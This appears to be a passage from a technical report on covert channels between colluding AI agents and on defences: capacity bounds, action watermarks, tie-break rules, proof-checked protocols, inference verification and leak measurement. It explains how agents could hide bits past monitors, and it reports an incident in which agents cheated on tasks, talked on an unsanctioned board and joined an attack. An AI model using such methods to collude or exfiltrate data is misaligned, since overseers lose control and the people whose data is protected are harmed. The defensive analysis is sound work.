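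Tailor explains the spread by how much choice each kind of task allows. Planning fits this explanation, and so does summarisation if the summaries had to follow a tight format. Tool use fits less well, because Tailor counts it among the tasks with the most choice but its advantage is only 0.131. To test the explanation, he would have to count the valid alternatives in each kind of task and compare log2 of that count with the advantage.

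### How a measured zero leaves room for a leak

A recovery advantage of zero means that one guesser failed against the senders in one test, whereas the count of alternatives applies to any sender and receiver. The two figures can differ because the tested senders hid their values in wording or field order, which the schema removed, rather than in the choice among valid values.

They can also differ when the sender uses the choice to the full. Suppose agent_3 and agent_5 are equally suitable, and the sender and receiver share a secret list of coin flips, K. The sender names agent_3 if its hidden bit matches the next flip and agent_5 if it doesn't. To anyone without the list, both names are equally likely whatever the hidden bit is. A guesser trained on a million such messages would still have an advantage of exactly zero, while the receiver reads a full bit from every message:

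I(S; M | A) = 0, but I(S; M | A, K) = 1

The log2 N limit still holds when the receiver has the list, because a choice between two names can carry at most log2 2 = 1 bit.

Some information can leak even when the receiver's best guess doesn't change. Suppose the hidden value is "no" 90% of the time. The sender names agent_5 when the value is "yes", and picks agent_3 or agent_5 at random when it is "no". A receiver that sees agent_3 knows that the value is "no". If it sees agent_5, the chance of "yes" rises from 10% to about 18%, so "no" is still the best guess. The recovery advantage is zero, yet each message passes about 0.09 bits on average. Tailor reports an advantage of 0.0000 and an estimated leak of 0.0636 bits in his strictest tests. That estimate could reflect a leak of this kind or an error from limited data.

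Tailor treats a low advantage as evidence, not proof. He also tested his full protocol, which admits a message only after a program has verified it, against a search procedure that looked for better hiding strategies. Once the protocol had closed the channels in the format, the search quickly shifted to strategies that used the choice between valid plans and the details of tool arguments. The highest recovery advantage was only 0.05, but the worst-case estimate of the leak was 2.585 bits, which is log2 6, the capacity of a free choice among six alternatives. Tailor doesn't explain where the figure comes from, so the match may be a coincidence.

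### Watermarks in an agent's actions

Research on watermarks gives more direct evidence that agents have usable freedom in their choices. Companies that own agents want to prove that a log of actions came from their agent, but they often can't rely on a mark in the agent's text because outsiders may never see most of it. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms in which 82.8% showed only the agent's final actions and hid its reasoning. Several groups have therefore put the mark in the actions instead. An owner who does this is deliberately using the choice among valid actions as a channel, and so has good reason to measure how much information it can carry.

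*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has the agent give a probability for each action open to it. It then uses a secret key and the bits of an identifier to choose an action, where ordinary software would draw one at random. Each action is still chosen with the probability the agent gave it. Someone with the key and the log can later recover the identifier.

They tested this on ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks in a text simulation, and on ToolBench, where it answers requests by calling web services:

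| Model and benchmark | Bits per step | Success without mark | Success with mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Chat, ALFWorld, standard tasks | 1.19 | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat, ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 1.34 | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat, ToolBench | 0.49 | 59.9% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ALFWorld, standard tasks | 2.28 | 70.6% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 1.96 | 71.7% | 72.8% |
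| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ToolBench | 0.78 | 75.6% | 75.8% |

Small amounts of information per step add up over a task. With DeepSeek-Chat, a whole task carried 25 to 28 bits on ALFWorld and about 5 on ToolBench. The agents did their work about as well as before. The largest drop in success was 2.8 points, which could easily be due to chance in 420 attempts. But a cruder watermark that makes favoured actions more likely cut DeepSeek-Chat's success on the standard household tasks from 89.5% to 78.8%.

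An overseer therefore can't rely on poor performance to reveal a signalling agent, or on how often it picks each action, since AgentMark leaves those frequencies unchanged. But an agent that matches honest frequencies can signal no more than the entropy of its honest choices. Huang and colleagues checked this limit on the steps where the mark carried at least one bit. On ToolBench, DeepSeek-Chat's choices on those steps had an average entropy of 1.38 to 1.97 bits, depending on the type of request, and the mark carried 0.79 to 1.47 bits. The mark carried less than the entropy in all 36 combinations of model and task type. When the agent strongly preferred one action, the mark could carry very little.

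These figures don't apply directly to two colluding agents. Huang and colleagues' software steered the choices from outside the model, so the results measure how much information the choices could carry but don't show that a model would learn to use them this way unprompted. The verifier also had the logged probabilities for each step, whereas a receiving agent would normally see only the action.

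### How much choice an agent has

The amount of room also depends on how the software obtains a choice from the model. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured tool choices on ToolBench for five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The choices had 1.32 to 1.99 bits of entropy per step, of which a watermark could use 1.01 to 1.51 bits. This is two to three times what AgentMark achieved with DeepSeek-Chat on the same benchmark, but the models and setup were different. When Ji and colleagues obtained the probabilities in two ways, the entropies of individual steps correlated at only 0.13. An honest baseline therefore has to be measured with the deployed system's own prompts and sampling method, as well as its engine and schema.

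Ji and colleagues also sorted the 2,128 tools into 100 groups of tools with similar meanings and encoded the mark in the choice of group. Between 42% and 50% of the capacity remained. Roughly half of the capacity therefore came from choosing among similar tools, which a designer might be able to merge, and the rest came from choosing between different kinds of tool.

The closest parallel to the assignee field is *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which embeds a watermark in a router agent's choice of which near-equivalent agent gets a sub-task. A separate program scores every candidate on how well its described abilities match the sub-task, and on conditions such as its current workload. If two or more candidates score closely enough, the choice between them carries one bit. The router embeds nothing when one candidate is clearly better.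 Zhang and colleagues report that task performance stayed high on four routing benchmarks. A defender could use the same kind of score to estimate how often an agent has a real choice of assignee.

People who study the logs may be able to learn such a code, depending on its design. In *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker without the key 200 marked logs and had it forge the mark in 50 others. The forgeries passed as genuine 17, 9 and 41 times against three versions of the mark whose patterns recurred across sessions, and once against a fourth whose pattern changed every session. Forging a mark isn't the same as reading it, but both depend on learning the sender's preferences from its logs. All four versions marked the same logged tasks, so the attacker's success depended on the code and is little evidence of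 how much information the choices could carry.

A watermark that preserves an agent's behaviour cannot encode any information if the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. *TRACE* (2026), another watermarking study, describes this as an intrinsic limit of such watermarks. A colluding sender faces the same limit only while someone compares its choices with those of honest agents.

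## Can the choice among valid values be taken away?

When several agents are equally suitable for a job, the receiver needs one name, but the sender doesn't have to choose it. A designer can use a public rule to choose the name, require proof that the sender followed the rules, or rerun the sender's model to check that it picks the same name.

### A tie-break rule for the assignee

Suppose agent_3, agent_5 and agent_8 could all take the next step. Instead of naming one of them, the sender lists all three:

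```json
"assignees": ["agent_3", "agent_5", "agent_8"]
```

The trusted checker sorts the list and applies a tie-break rule. The simplest rule picks the agent with the lowest number, but agent_1 would then get far more work than agent_8. A random draw spreads the work more evenly. If the checker draws 3,481 for this task, it divides by 3, gets a remainder of 1, and moves one place down the list to agent_5. It writes that name into the report and deletes the list. Priorities have a natural order, so a fixed rule such as taking the higher of two acceptable levels works without a draw.

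If the list is honest, the sender has no influence on the name. Let A include the set of suitable agents, and let R be the number drawn. Only one assignee is then possible, so

H(M | A, R) = 0

The checker has to delete the list because a list can carry more information than a single name. Eight agents allow 2⁸ − 1 = 255 different lists, or 7.99 bits, compared with 3 bits for one name.

### When the sender controls the list

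The rule works only if someone checks the list. Otherwise, a sender that wants to name agent_5 can list agent_5 alone, and the field can carry 3 bits again.

A designer could require the sender to list exactly four names, from which the checker draws one. The receiver then sees one name out of eight, which is 3 bits, but the draw accounts for 2 of them, so the sender can pass only 1 bit. If the receiver knows which number was drawn, however, the sender can pass more by choosing among five lists of consecutive agents, from agents 1–4 to agents 5–8. A receiver that sees agent_5 and knows that the checker took the second name can work out that the list was agents 4–7. The field then carries log2 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Publishing the number lets outsiders check the draw, but it also helps a colluding receiver.

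Honest agents often couldn't list four names, since 60% of tasks in the earlier example had only one suitable agent. It is safer for the checker to work out the list itself from each agent's registered skills and current workload. The sender then only describes the task, but it may still have some choice in how to do so. If it can label a job either "frontend" or "design", and the two labels lead to different agents, it can signal through the label.

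### When the sender can retry

Even with an honest list, the sender still has a choice if it can see the result of a draw, withdraw the report and submit it again. With three suitable agents and a new draw each time, the sender gets the agent it wants in three attempts on average. If the checker allows t attempts, the sender chooses among at most t results, so it can pass at most log2 t bits.

The checker can prevent this by fixing one number per task, so that resubmitting the same list gives the same name. The number must also not depend on anything the sender can change. If the checker computed it from the message text, the sender could get a new draw by changing its confidence from 0.85 to 0.84.

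If two companies run the agents, they may not trust each other to draw the number. They can instead use a coin-flip protocol, in which each side commits to a secret number before either reveals one, and the two numbers together determine the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses such a protocol in its design for a gateway that cleans the network traffic of AI data centres. Some fields in network messages, such as the starting sequence number of a connection, can hold almost any value, so the gateway overwrites them with random ones. Setting these fields by a predictable rule would also close the hidden channel, but attackers could then guess the numbers and hijack connections. The protocol needs a penalty for refusing to reveal a number, because a side that dislikes the result could otherwise refuse and in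 effect get another try.

### CLBC: proof before admission

Tailor's protocol, CLBC, combines a tie-break rule with a requirement that the sender prove it followed the rules. Each message goes through these steps:

1. The sender reduces the permitted information to a small structured object, Z, such as a tool, a priority and a decision. This is the bottleneck representation. It may depend only on the permitted information and on public randomness: Z = Encode(A, R).
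2. A fixed procedure turns Z into the message. This deterministic rendering, M = Render(Z, R), leaves the sender no choice of wording.
3. The public randomness R comes from a source agreed in advance, such as a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule. It breaks ties, and the sender can't replace it with a number it prefers.
4. The message includes a digest, a short fingerprint of the conversation so far. If anyone alters or replaces an earlier message, the digests no longer match.
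5. The sender attaches a proof, and a small verifier checks it together with the rule version, the randomness, the digest, the schema of Z and the canonical form. If any check fails, the message never enters the conversation.

The proof can be a certificate from secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it.

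Tailor derives a bound on what a whole conversation T can leak:

I(S; T | A, R) ≤ Σ I(S; Zₜ | Cₜ) + Σ rₜ

Here Cₜ is the permitted information, the public randomness and the earlier messages, and rₜ is an allowance for channels that the checks don't fully close, such as timing. If Z depends only on A and R, the first sum is zero. The second sum is an assumption that the designer has to justify separately.

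The first sum is zero only if Encode ignores the hidden value. If a language model does the encoding, the proof would have to cover the model's computation, and proving that is extremely slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token to prove the output of Llama 2 7B, a small model. Tailor measured a median of 27.53 seconds for a whole turn with full proofs, so his proofs almost certainly don't cover a model's computation. The proofs can show that the message follows from Z, but a model could still choose Z to send a signal. Only a tie-break rule whose inputs the model doesn't control would prevent that.

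Even 27.53 seconds is too slow for many uses, since a conversation of 20 messages would take more than nine minutes. Tailor also tested a version that proves about one turn in six and runs the other checks on every turn. The unproved turns took a median of 0.327 milliseconds. A 20-message conversation would need only three or four proofs.

If the sender knows which turns need a proof, it can break the rules on the others. The verifier should therefore pick turns at random after the sender has committed to its messages. If a fraction f of the messages is invalid, m random checks find at least one invalid message with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m. For f = 1%, 460 checks give a 99% chance of finding one.

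In its search against the protocol, reported in the previous section, Tailor tried simple mathematical codes for the hidden values, such as shifts, permutations and hashes. The search scored each code on how much it leaked and how useful the messages remained, and penalized codes that leaked enough to attract attention. Usefulness never fell below 0.867 on Tailor's scale. But the smallest search used only 60 training steps and 15 strategies, and a capable model with much more training might find better codes.

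### Rerunning the model

A verifier that has a copy of the sender's model can check its output without any proof. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* against an attacker who controls the server running a model and hides the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, in ordinary replies. The attacker can change every reply, and an outside partner can send any question and read the answers. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker has no other way to get the weights out, such as timing, and that trusted systems log every input, output and seed.

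The seed is a number from which the sampler computes all its random choices. In a common method, the sampler adds a random amount of noise to the model's score for each token and picks the highest total. With invented numbers, and treating each name as one token, the choice of assignee might look like this:

| Candidate | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| agent_3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
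| agent_5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| agent_8 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

An honest sampler must send agent_5. If a tampered one sends agent_3 instead, the verifier recomputes the scores and the noise and finds that agent_3 ranks well below agent_5. The AgentMark watermark from the previous section, which an auditor can't detect by counting names, would fail this check too.

The verifier feeds the model the question and the finished reply together and gets the scores for every position in one pass. This typically processes tokens 3 to 10 times faster than generating the reply again. For a structured message, the verifier also has to apply the same token mask as the sender.

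### Rounding errors

The verifier can't require an exact match, because the same model can produce slightly different scores on two runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. On a server, the order can depend on how many other requests the hardware is processing. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is selected.

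Even with the same seed, a model's output occasionally changes, and this is hard to avoid. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides used the same seed. When Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, the replies branched at about 5% of points. With Llama 3.1 8B on their own system, the replies branched at only 0.2% of points.

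A verifier therefore accepts every token that rounding errors could plausibly have produced. If Aₜ is the set of acceptable tokens at position t, an attacker who wants to pass the check can hide at most

Σ log2 |Aₜ| bits

in the reply. Where only one token is acceptable, the attacker can hide nothing.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on replies to 500 ordinary chat prompts. For Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, the check cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the maximum, while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of honest tokens. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one day. But under the threat model, the attacker's partner can write the prompts, and some prompts make the output less predictable. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) reports a slowdown of only 60 to 118 times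 for such prompts across six models.

Slowing a leak protects model weights because they are so large, but agents may try to pass much smaller secrets. The maximum for Qwen3-30B is about 17 bits per token, and 0.5% of that is roughly 0.09 bits. At that rate, an attacker could hide a 128-bit encryption key in about 1,500 tokens of free text. A task report would probably leave less room, because the schema determines most of its tokens.

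Better software can narrow the gap. Karvonen and colleagues describe work showing that modified programs can give identical results however busy the server is, as long as the hardware stays the same. The verifier can then require an exact match. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest that the sampler break near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.

The seed must also be out of the sender's control. Otherwise, a tampered server could try seeds until one produced agent_3, log that seed and pass the check. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted source of seeds, a limit on restarts and a record of each restart.

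### Why greedy decoding is not enough

Greedy decoding, or a temperature of zero, always takes the token with the highest score, so it needs no seed, but rounding errors can still change the result. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of a large Qwen model on the same input produced 80 different outputs. Rounding is a particular problem when two agents are equally suitable, because the model may give them almost identical scores. A tampered sampler could then pick either name, and the verifier would have to accept it. Sampling with a seed adds random noise to each score, which usually leaves a clear gap between the two totals.

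Even perfectly repeatable greedy decoding removes only the randomness of sampling, and the model can still base its choice on anything in its input. Suppose an agent has read a confidential medical file and has learned in training to name agent_5 if the patient has a certain diagnosis and agent_3 if not. Let X be the agent's whole input, which includes both the permitted information A and the diagnosis S. Then

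H(M | X) = 0, but H(M | A) can be as high as log2 N

Greedy decoding even makes the signal more reliable, because no random choice interferes with it. A verifier that reruns the model on the same input gets the same name and approves the message. Rinberg and colleagues state that their method doesn't protect against a model whose intended behaviour reveals its weights.

The remedies therefore work against different attackers:

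| Remedy | Tampered sampler | Model that itself prefers to signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tie-break by the checker | works if the checker controls the list and the draw | works under the same conditions |
| CLBC | works for every step the proof covers | works only if the model can't influence Z |
| Rerunning with a trusted seed | limits the leak to near-ties | doesn't work |
| Greedy decoding alone | doesn't work, because the sampler can ignore it | doesn't work |

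If no tie-break rule fits, a designer can have a separate model choose the assignee from the permitted information alone. This model never sees the diagnosis, so its choice can't reveal it. The permitted information must come from a trusted source, because the agent that read the file could otherwise pass on the diagnosis through its summary. Sometimes the choice also depends on the secret, for example when the diagnosis determines which specialist should see the patient next.

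## How is the remaining capacity measured, and what does a small figure prove?

Even a tight format leaves the sender some choices, and a defender needs a figure for how much those choices can carry. Four measures are in common use:

| Measure | What the figure is | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count of permitted messages | an upper bound for any sender | leaves out features the designer forgot to count |
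| Entropy of honest output | an estimate, and an upper bound only for senders that match honest output | doesn't limit a sender that departs from honest habits |
| Mutual information between hidden and recovered bits | an estimate for one hiding scheme, and so a lower bound on capacity | another scheme may pass more |
| Recovery advantage | evidence of a leak if it is high, and so a lower bound | a weak guesser misses leaks, and flawed test data can create false ones |

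### The full count for a task report

The status field of the task report can carry 2 bits, the priority 1.58, a two-decimal confidence 6.66, the assignee 3, the evidence record 4 and the note 262.8. Free field order adds 9.49. Independent choices multiply the number of possible messages, so their bits add up:

| Format | Bits per report | Bits in 100 reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free field order, two-decimal confidence, note | 289.5 | about 28,950 |
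| Field order fixed | 280 | about 28,000 |
| Note removed as well | 17.24 | 1,724 |
| Confidence in tenths as well | 14.04 | 1,404 |
| Status, evidence and confidence settled by the inputs as well | 4.58 | 458 |

The first row excludes spacing, escapes and other formatting choices, which could add a lot of capacity. In the last row, the sender controls only the priority and the assignee, so there are 24 possible reports.

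An overseer who knows the right answer to each task can get a tighter limit than the count. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, tested this with a small language model that read made-up incident records and sent each incident to one of 16 routes. A trusted program reduced every message to the name of a route or the word REJECT. The 17 possible outputs can carry log2 17 ≈ 4.09 bits, but each incident has only one correct route, so a sender can signal private facts only by making mistakes. If a share ε of the messages is wrong and there are K possible outputs, Fano's inequality applies again, and each message can reveal at most

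h(ε) + ε log2(K − 1)

bits about the rest of the record, with h the coin entropy as before. For a yes-or-no fact that is equally likely to be true or false on every route, the limit falls to 2ε.

Before the program rewrote the messages, a decoder recovered such a fact in all 8,192 test rounds from a sender built to reveal it. Afterwards, the same decoder was right 49.95% of the time. The sender chose the wrong route in 115 rounds (1.4%), so no decoder could have learned more than 0.028 bits per message. A sender that made more mistakes could leak more, but the overseer would see its error rate rise. The method doesn't help with the 24 task reports in the last row of the table, because none of them is a mistake.

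### What honest output can't rule out

The entropy of honest output is usually far below the count, but it establishes little about safety, even for an auditor who knows the honest distribution exactly and sees every message. Pandey and colleagues show this with an example in which each message contains the correct route and one extra bit. An honest sender flips a coin to set the extra bit. A second sender uses it to report a private fact that is true of half the records. Both senders produce the same messages equally often on every route, but the first reveals nothing about the private fact and the second reveals a full bit.

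In general, if the messages match the honest distribution, the leak can still be anywhere between zero and a maximum that depends on how much the messages and the private facts vary. The match proves that nothing leaks only if the task already determines the message or the private fact. More data doesn't help unless the auditor knows which private fact goes with each message. In the example, a single such pairing lets the auditor tell the two senders apart 75% of the time. But giving the auditor the pairings means revealing the records that the system was supposed to protect.

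The entropy figure can also be hard to compare or trust. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a study of signalling between language models in games, left each provider's sampling settings at their defaults. Those settings affect entropy, so the study's entropy figures for different models can't be compared. The study instead compares the numbers each model chose with random numbers substituted for them under the same settings.

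Sample size matters most for free text. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can use N samples to guarantee an entropy above about 2 log2 N bits plus a constant. The same limit applies to guaranteed lower bounds on mutual information. For a million messages, the limit is about 40 bits plus the constant, while the note can carry 262.8 bits. An auditor who finds no proof of a large leak in a million notes has therefore learned little, since the sample could not have provided such proof.

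### Hidden bits in, recovered bits out

Instead of observing honest agents, a tester can try to get information through, as Metere did in his benchmark of canonicalisation. If X is a hidden bit and Y the decoder's guess, their mutual information is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log2 [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over the four combinations of hidden bit and guess. The result is 1 bit if the decoder always recovers the hidden bit, and zero if its guesses have nothing to do with it. A decoder can't recover more than the messages contain, so, apart from sampling error, the result is a lower bound on the capacity.

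Sampling error tends to push the result up, because even two unrelated coins will show some association in a finite number of flips. The Miller–Madow correction subtracts the average size of this error,

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where r and c are the numbers of different values that X and Y take, and N is the number of pairs. Metere sets negative results to zero.

Suppose a decoder guesses 400 hidden bits and gets 52% right by luck, with ones and zeros evenly split in both the bits and the guesses. The uncorrected result is 0.0012 bits and the correction is 0.0018, so the corrected result is zero. A common shortcut calculates capacity from the accuracy a alone, as 1 − h(a), which gives 0.0012 bits for an accuracy of either 52% or 48%. Chance results on either side of 50% therefore never cancel out, which is why Metere rejects the shortcut for channels that may be closed.

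The correction works perfectly when the decoder's output never changes, because the result and the correction are then both exactly zero. If the guesses vary but are unrelated to the hidden bits, the corrected result will still be above zero in about a third of large tests. The correction can also hide small leaks. A decoder whose true accuracy is 52% would show zero in more than half of tests with 400 bits. A reported zero therefore means little without the number of bits tested.

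The figure also applies only to the hiding schemes that the tester tried. Metere recommends adding schemes suited to the field, because the messages of a bank and a hospital offer different places to hide data.

### When a guesser succeeds or fails

Recovery advantage, which measures how much better a trained guesser does than the best blind guess, is simpler to calculate. A high value can prove a leak. In the routing test, the decoder made no errors in 8,192 rounds when it read the messages before the trusted program rewrote them. Pandey and colleagues calculate from this, with 95% confidence, that each message revealed at least 0.995 bits.

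Small advantages take many more messages to detect. According to Tailor, the required number grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the advantage. By a standard bound, a tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 150 messages to detect an advantage of ten percentage points and about 15,000 to detect one of a single point.

An advantage over chance can also come from how a test is built. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) describes 244 pairs of agent runs that differed only in a secret the agents held and never openly disclosed. A classifier used 33 features of the agents' behaviour to try to tell the two runs in each pair apart. It was right 56.6% of the time at one run length, far more often than chance could explain, but only about 50% of the time at a shorter and a longer one. The study traces the difference to how the dataset was put together, not to the secret. A convincing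 test would have required generating the runs in random order or repeating each one several times.

A failed guess proves less than it seems to, because the result depends on what counts as success. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), an evaluation of defences against hidden messages, distinguishes exact recovery of the whole message from the share of correct bits. Suppose a receiver gets each bit of a 128-bit encryption key right with probability 95%. It recovers the whole key only about once in 700 attempts, so it would almost always fail a test of exact recovery. But it has about 91 bits of information about the key, which would let an attacker find the key far faster than by searching all 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

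*STEGOGUARD-LM* also counts how many bits the decoder returns, whether right or wrong. A decoder can return a full-length message even after the defence has destroyed all the hidden data, so this count does not show whether any data leaked.

### Budgets for many messages

Capacity per message is useful mainly for working out how much can leak in total. Tailor proves that limits on single messages add up over a conversation, even if the sender chooses each message in light of all the earlier ones. A designer can also work backwards from a total. To keep a 128-bit key from getting out in 1,000 reports, they must hold the average report below 0.128 bits. A free choice of priority and assignee carries 4.58 bits, so the sender could have that choice in only 27 reports, and a tie-break rule would have to determine both fields in the rest.

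Metere's system enforces such a limit with a ledger for each destination, which works like a bucket of permitted bits that refills at a fixed rate. Each suspicious message uses up bits, and the system delays or blocks further ones when the bucket is empty. If the bucket holds 64 bits and refills by 10 bits a day, the sender can transmit 13 reports of 4.58 bits at once and then about two a day. Sending a 128-bit key would take more than six days. Reports with no free choice use no bits, so honest agents that follow the tie-break rule could send any number of them.

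Metere's system scans the text of each message to estimate how much hidden information it could carry, and it deliberately estimates too high. Legitimate attachments and random identifiers can therefore use up the capacity budget. With a strict schema, the checker can deduct the exact capacity instead. It should also combine the totals for receivers that may be working together, because otherwise a sender working with five receivers gets a separate budget for each.

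A limit based on honest frequencies doesn't always add up across messages. Pandey and colleagues consider a private coin flip and a message with two possible values, which honest agents send two-thirds and one-third of the time. A single message can reveal at most 0.459 bits about the coin without changing those frequencies. Two messages about two coins can together reveal 1.394 bits, about three times as much, if the sender sees both coins before sending the first message. An auditor who doubled the single-message figure would therefore set the limit too low. Counting the possible values avoids this problem, since two messages with two values each can never carry more than 2 bits.

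### Whether, when and how often to send

A schema describes what a message contains, but the receiver also notices whether one arrives. According to *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, the study of agents' web requests, making or not making a request can carry 1 bit, and choosing among k distinguishable delays, data sizes or numbers of requests can carry log2 k bits. When agents in the study signaled by making or not making a request, the observer read the signal correctly 89.6% of the time.

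These signals can easily carry more information than the task report's content. If the receiver can tell in which second of a minute a report arrives, the timing can carry log2 60 ≈ 5.91 bits. If it can also see up to three rejected attempts, their number can carry another 2 bits. A report with 4.58 bits of content then has a total capacity of 12.5 bits. Silence can also carry information, since an agent that can choose each minute whether to send a report can pass 60 bits an hour, even if every report is identical.

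Metere found that rounding send times to a grid left about a fifth of the timing channel's capacity. Releasing messages at a fixed pace reduced the measured capacity to zero, but it makes users wait. His system can instead add random delays, which make users wait less but only weaken the signal.

Filler messages can hide an agent's silence from an outside observer, but not from a colluding receiver, which has to know which messages are real to do its job. A rule requiring exactly one report per completed task works better, because the checker can then treat a missing report as a fault. Metere accepts that the choice between sending and not sending always leaves at least one bit of capacity.

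### Agents that had no approved channel

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows that agents can communicate outside the channel a designer has in mind. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly cut off from the others, on a hacking benchmark. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board within five days, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

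The board was in the cache of a package repository, which the agents could use to install software. The repository did not isolate its users from one another, so agents looking for ways to cheat on impossible tasks noticed traces of one another there. They could then post messages using only their permission to install packages. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined.

A schema for messages between these agents would have made no difference, because they weren't supposed to communicate at all and their approved channel already had a capacity of zero. They also had little need to hide messages inside other messages, since much of what they posted was fairly readable text. A separate cache for each agent would probably have closed this route, but the agents had others. Wijk and colleagues found a board that was active five hours earlier, messages elsewhere in the same repository,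 and files that agents shared through outside services.

Even afterwards, the investigators could not list every message. They spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes. They believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board and that only a small part of the communication was elsewhere. A defender who counts channels in advance has less evidence than they did. A figure of 4.58 bits should therefore come with a list of what it covers and evidence that the agents share no writable storage or outside service.

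### Few bits, great harm

Schroeder de Witt argued in June 2026 that even if a defender counts every channel and shows that at most one bit can get through, this does not limit the damage, because the sender can use that bit to reveal the most damaging fact in the record. Leaks from ordinary software, by contrast, are not aimed at any particular part of a record.

If the two agents share enough background knowledge, the same fact may stand out to both, so they can agree on it without using any capacity, and the message has to carry only the answer. A bit can also select an action from a plan the agents already have. Naming one assignee could mean "wait" and naming another "start", and the harm would depend entirely on the plan.

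Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on bits supports a claim about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender isn't strategic.
- The agents lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact.

The last condition can be very strict. A diagnosis shared by 1% of patients has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. With a limit of 0.028 bits per message, as in the routing test, three messages about the same patient could carry more than that.

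He also expects the problem to grow as agents improve, because better planning will let them do more with each bit even as better monitoring reduces the number of bits. His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't test how often agents settle on the same fact without practice. The agents in *From Signals to Structure* needed repeated interaction, though copies of the same model might do better, since they share nearly all their background knowledge.

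Many kinds of harm, however, need far more than one bit. Schroeder de Witt concedes that ordinary capacity limits work when the harm is spread over many bits of the data. At 4.58 bits per report, stealing a one-gigabyte customer database would take about 1.7 billion reports.

Low capacity also makes it hard for agents to change their plans. A single bit is useful only while its prearranged meaning still fits the situation. If the target moves or a step fails, the agents have to describe something new. A 1,200-character plan, compressed to half a bit per character, contains 600 bits and would take 131 reports to send. The Hugging Face attack suggests how much communication a difficult joint project can need. The agents asked questions, assigned work, and shared failed attempts and tools, and Wijk and colleagues think they reached some milestones that no agent would have reached alone. Agents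 limited to a few bits per message could hardly have worked this way.

This reply doesn't cover simple plans that the agents already share. For those, Schroeder de Witt recommends designing systems to limit the resulting harm. In the task-report example, a designer could restrict what an agent may do based on a single report. If agent_5 can delete a database only after a person approves, a hidden "start" in the assignee field can only make it ask for approval.

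## Do strict formats make models reason worse?

A format that limits what agents can hide is useful only if the agents can still do their work in it. A model that has to fill in a schema may make more mistakes than one that writes freely, and researchers have disagreed since 2024 about the size and cause of this effect.

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024), which found that models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a format such as JSON or XML, and that stricter formats hurt performance more. According to *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), Tam and colleagues blamed a decline in the model's reasoning under constrained decoding. The engine vendor dottxt published a rebuttal in 2024, which *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) summarises as an objection to unfair comparisons. If the free-text and JSON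 runs also had different prompts, a difference in scores doesn't show that constrained decoding caused it.

A strict format can reduce accuracy in two ways. Being asked for JSON may change how the model works through the problem, and the mask then blocks tokens the model would otherwise have written. To separate these effects, a tester has to run each model on the same questions in free text, with a request for JSON, and with both the request and the mask.

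### Four studies from 2026

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX as the formats. Requesting a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with a decoding mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough to produce the change.

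Lee and colleagues also tested four closed models. GPT-5 nano, the oldest, lost 5.2 points when asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost nothing on average, and all three scored slightly higher than in free text when a JSON mask was added. But GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points under an XML mask. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it only for JSON.

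Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found nearly the opposite. He tested three open models on 200 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, with five random seeds:

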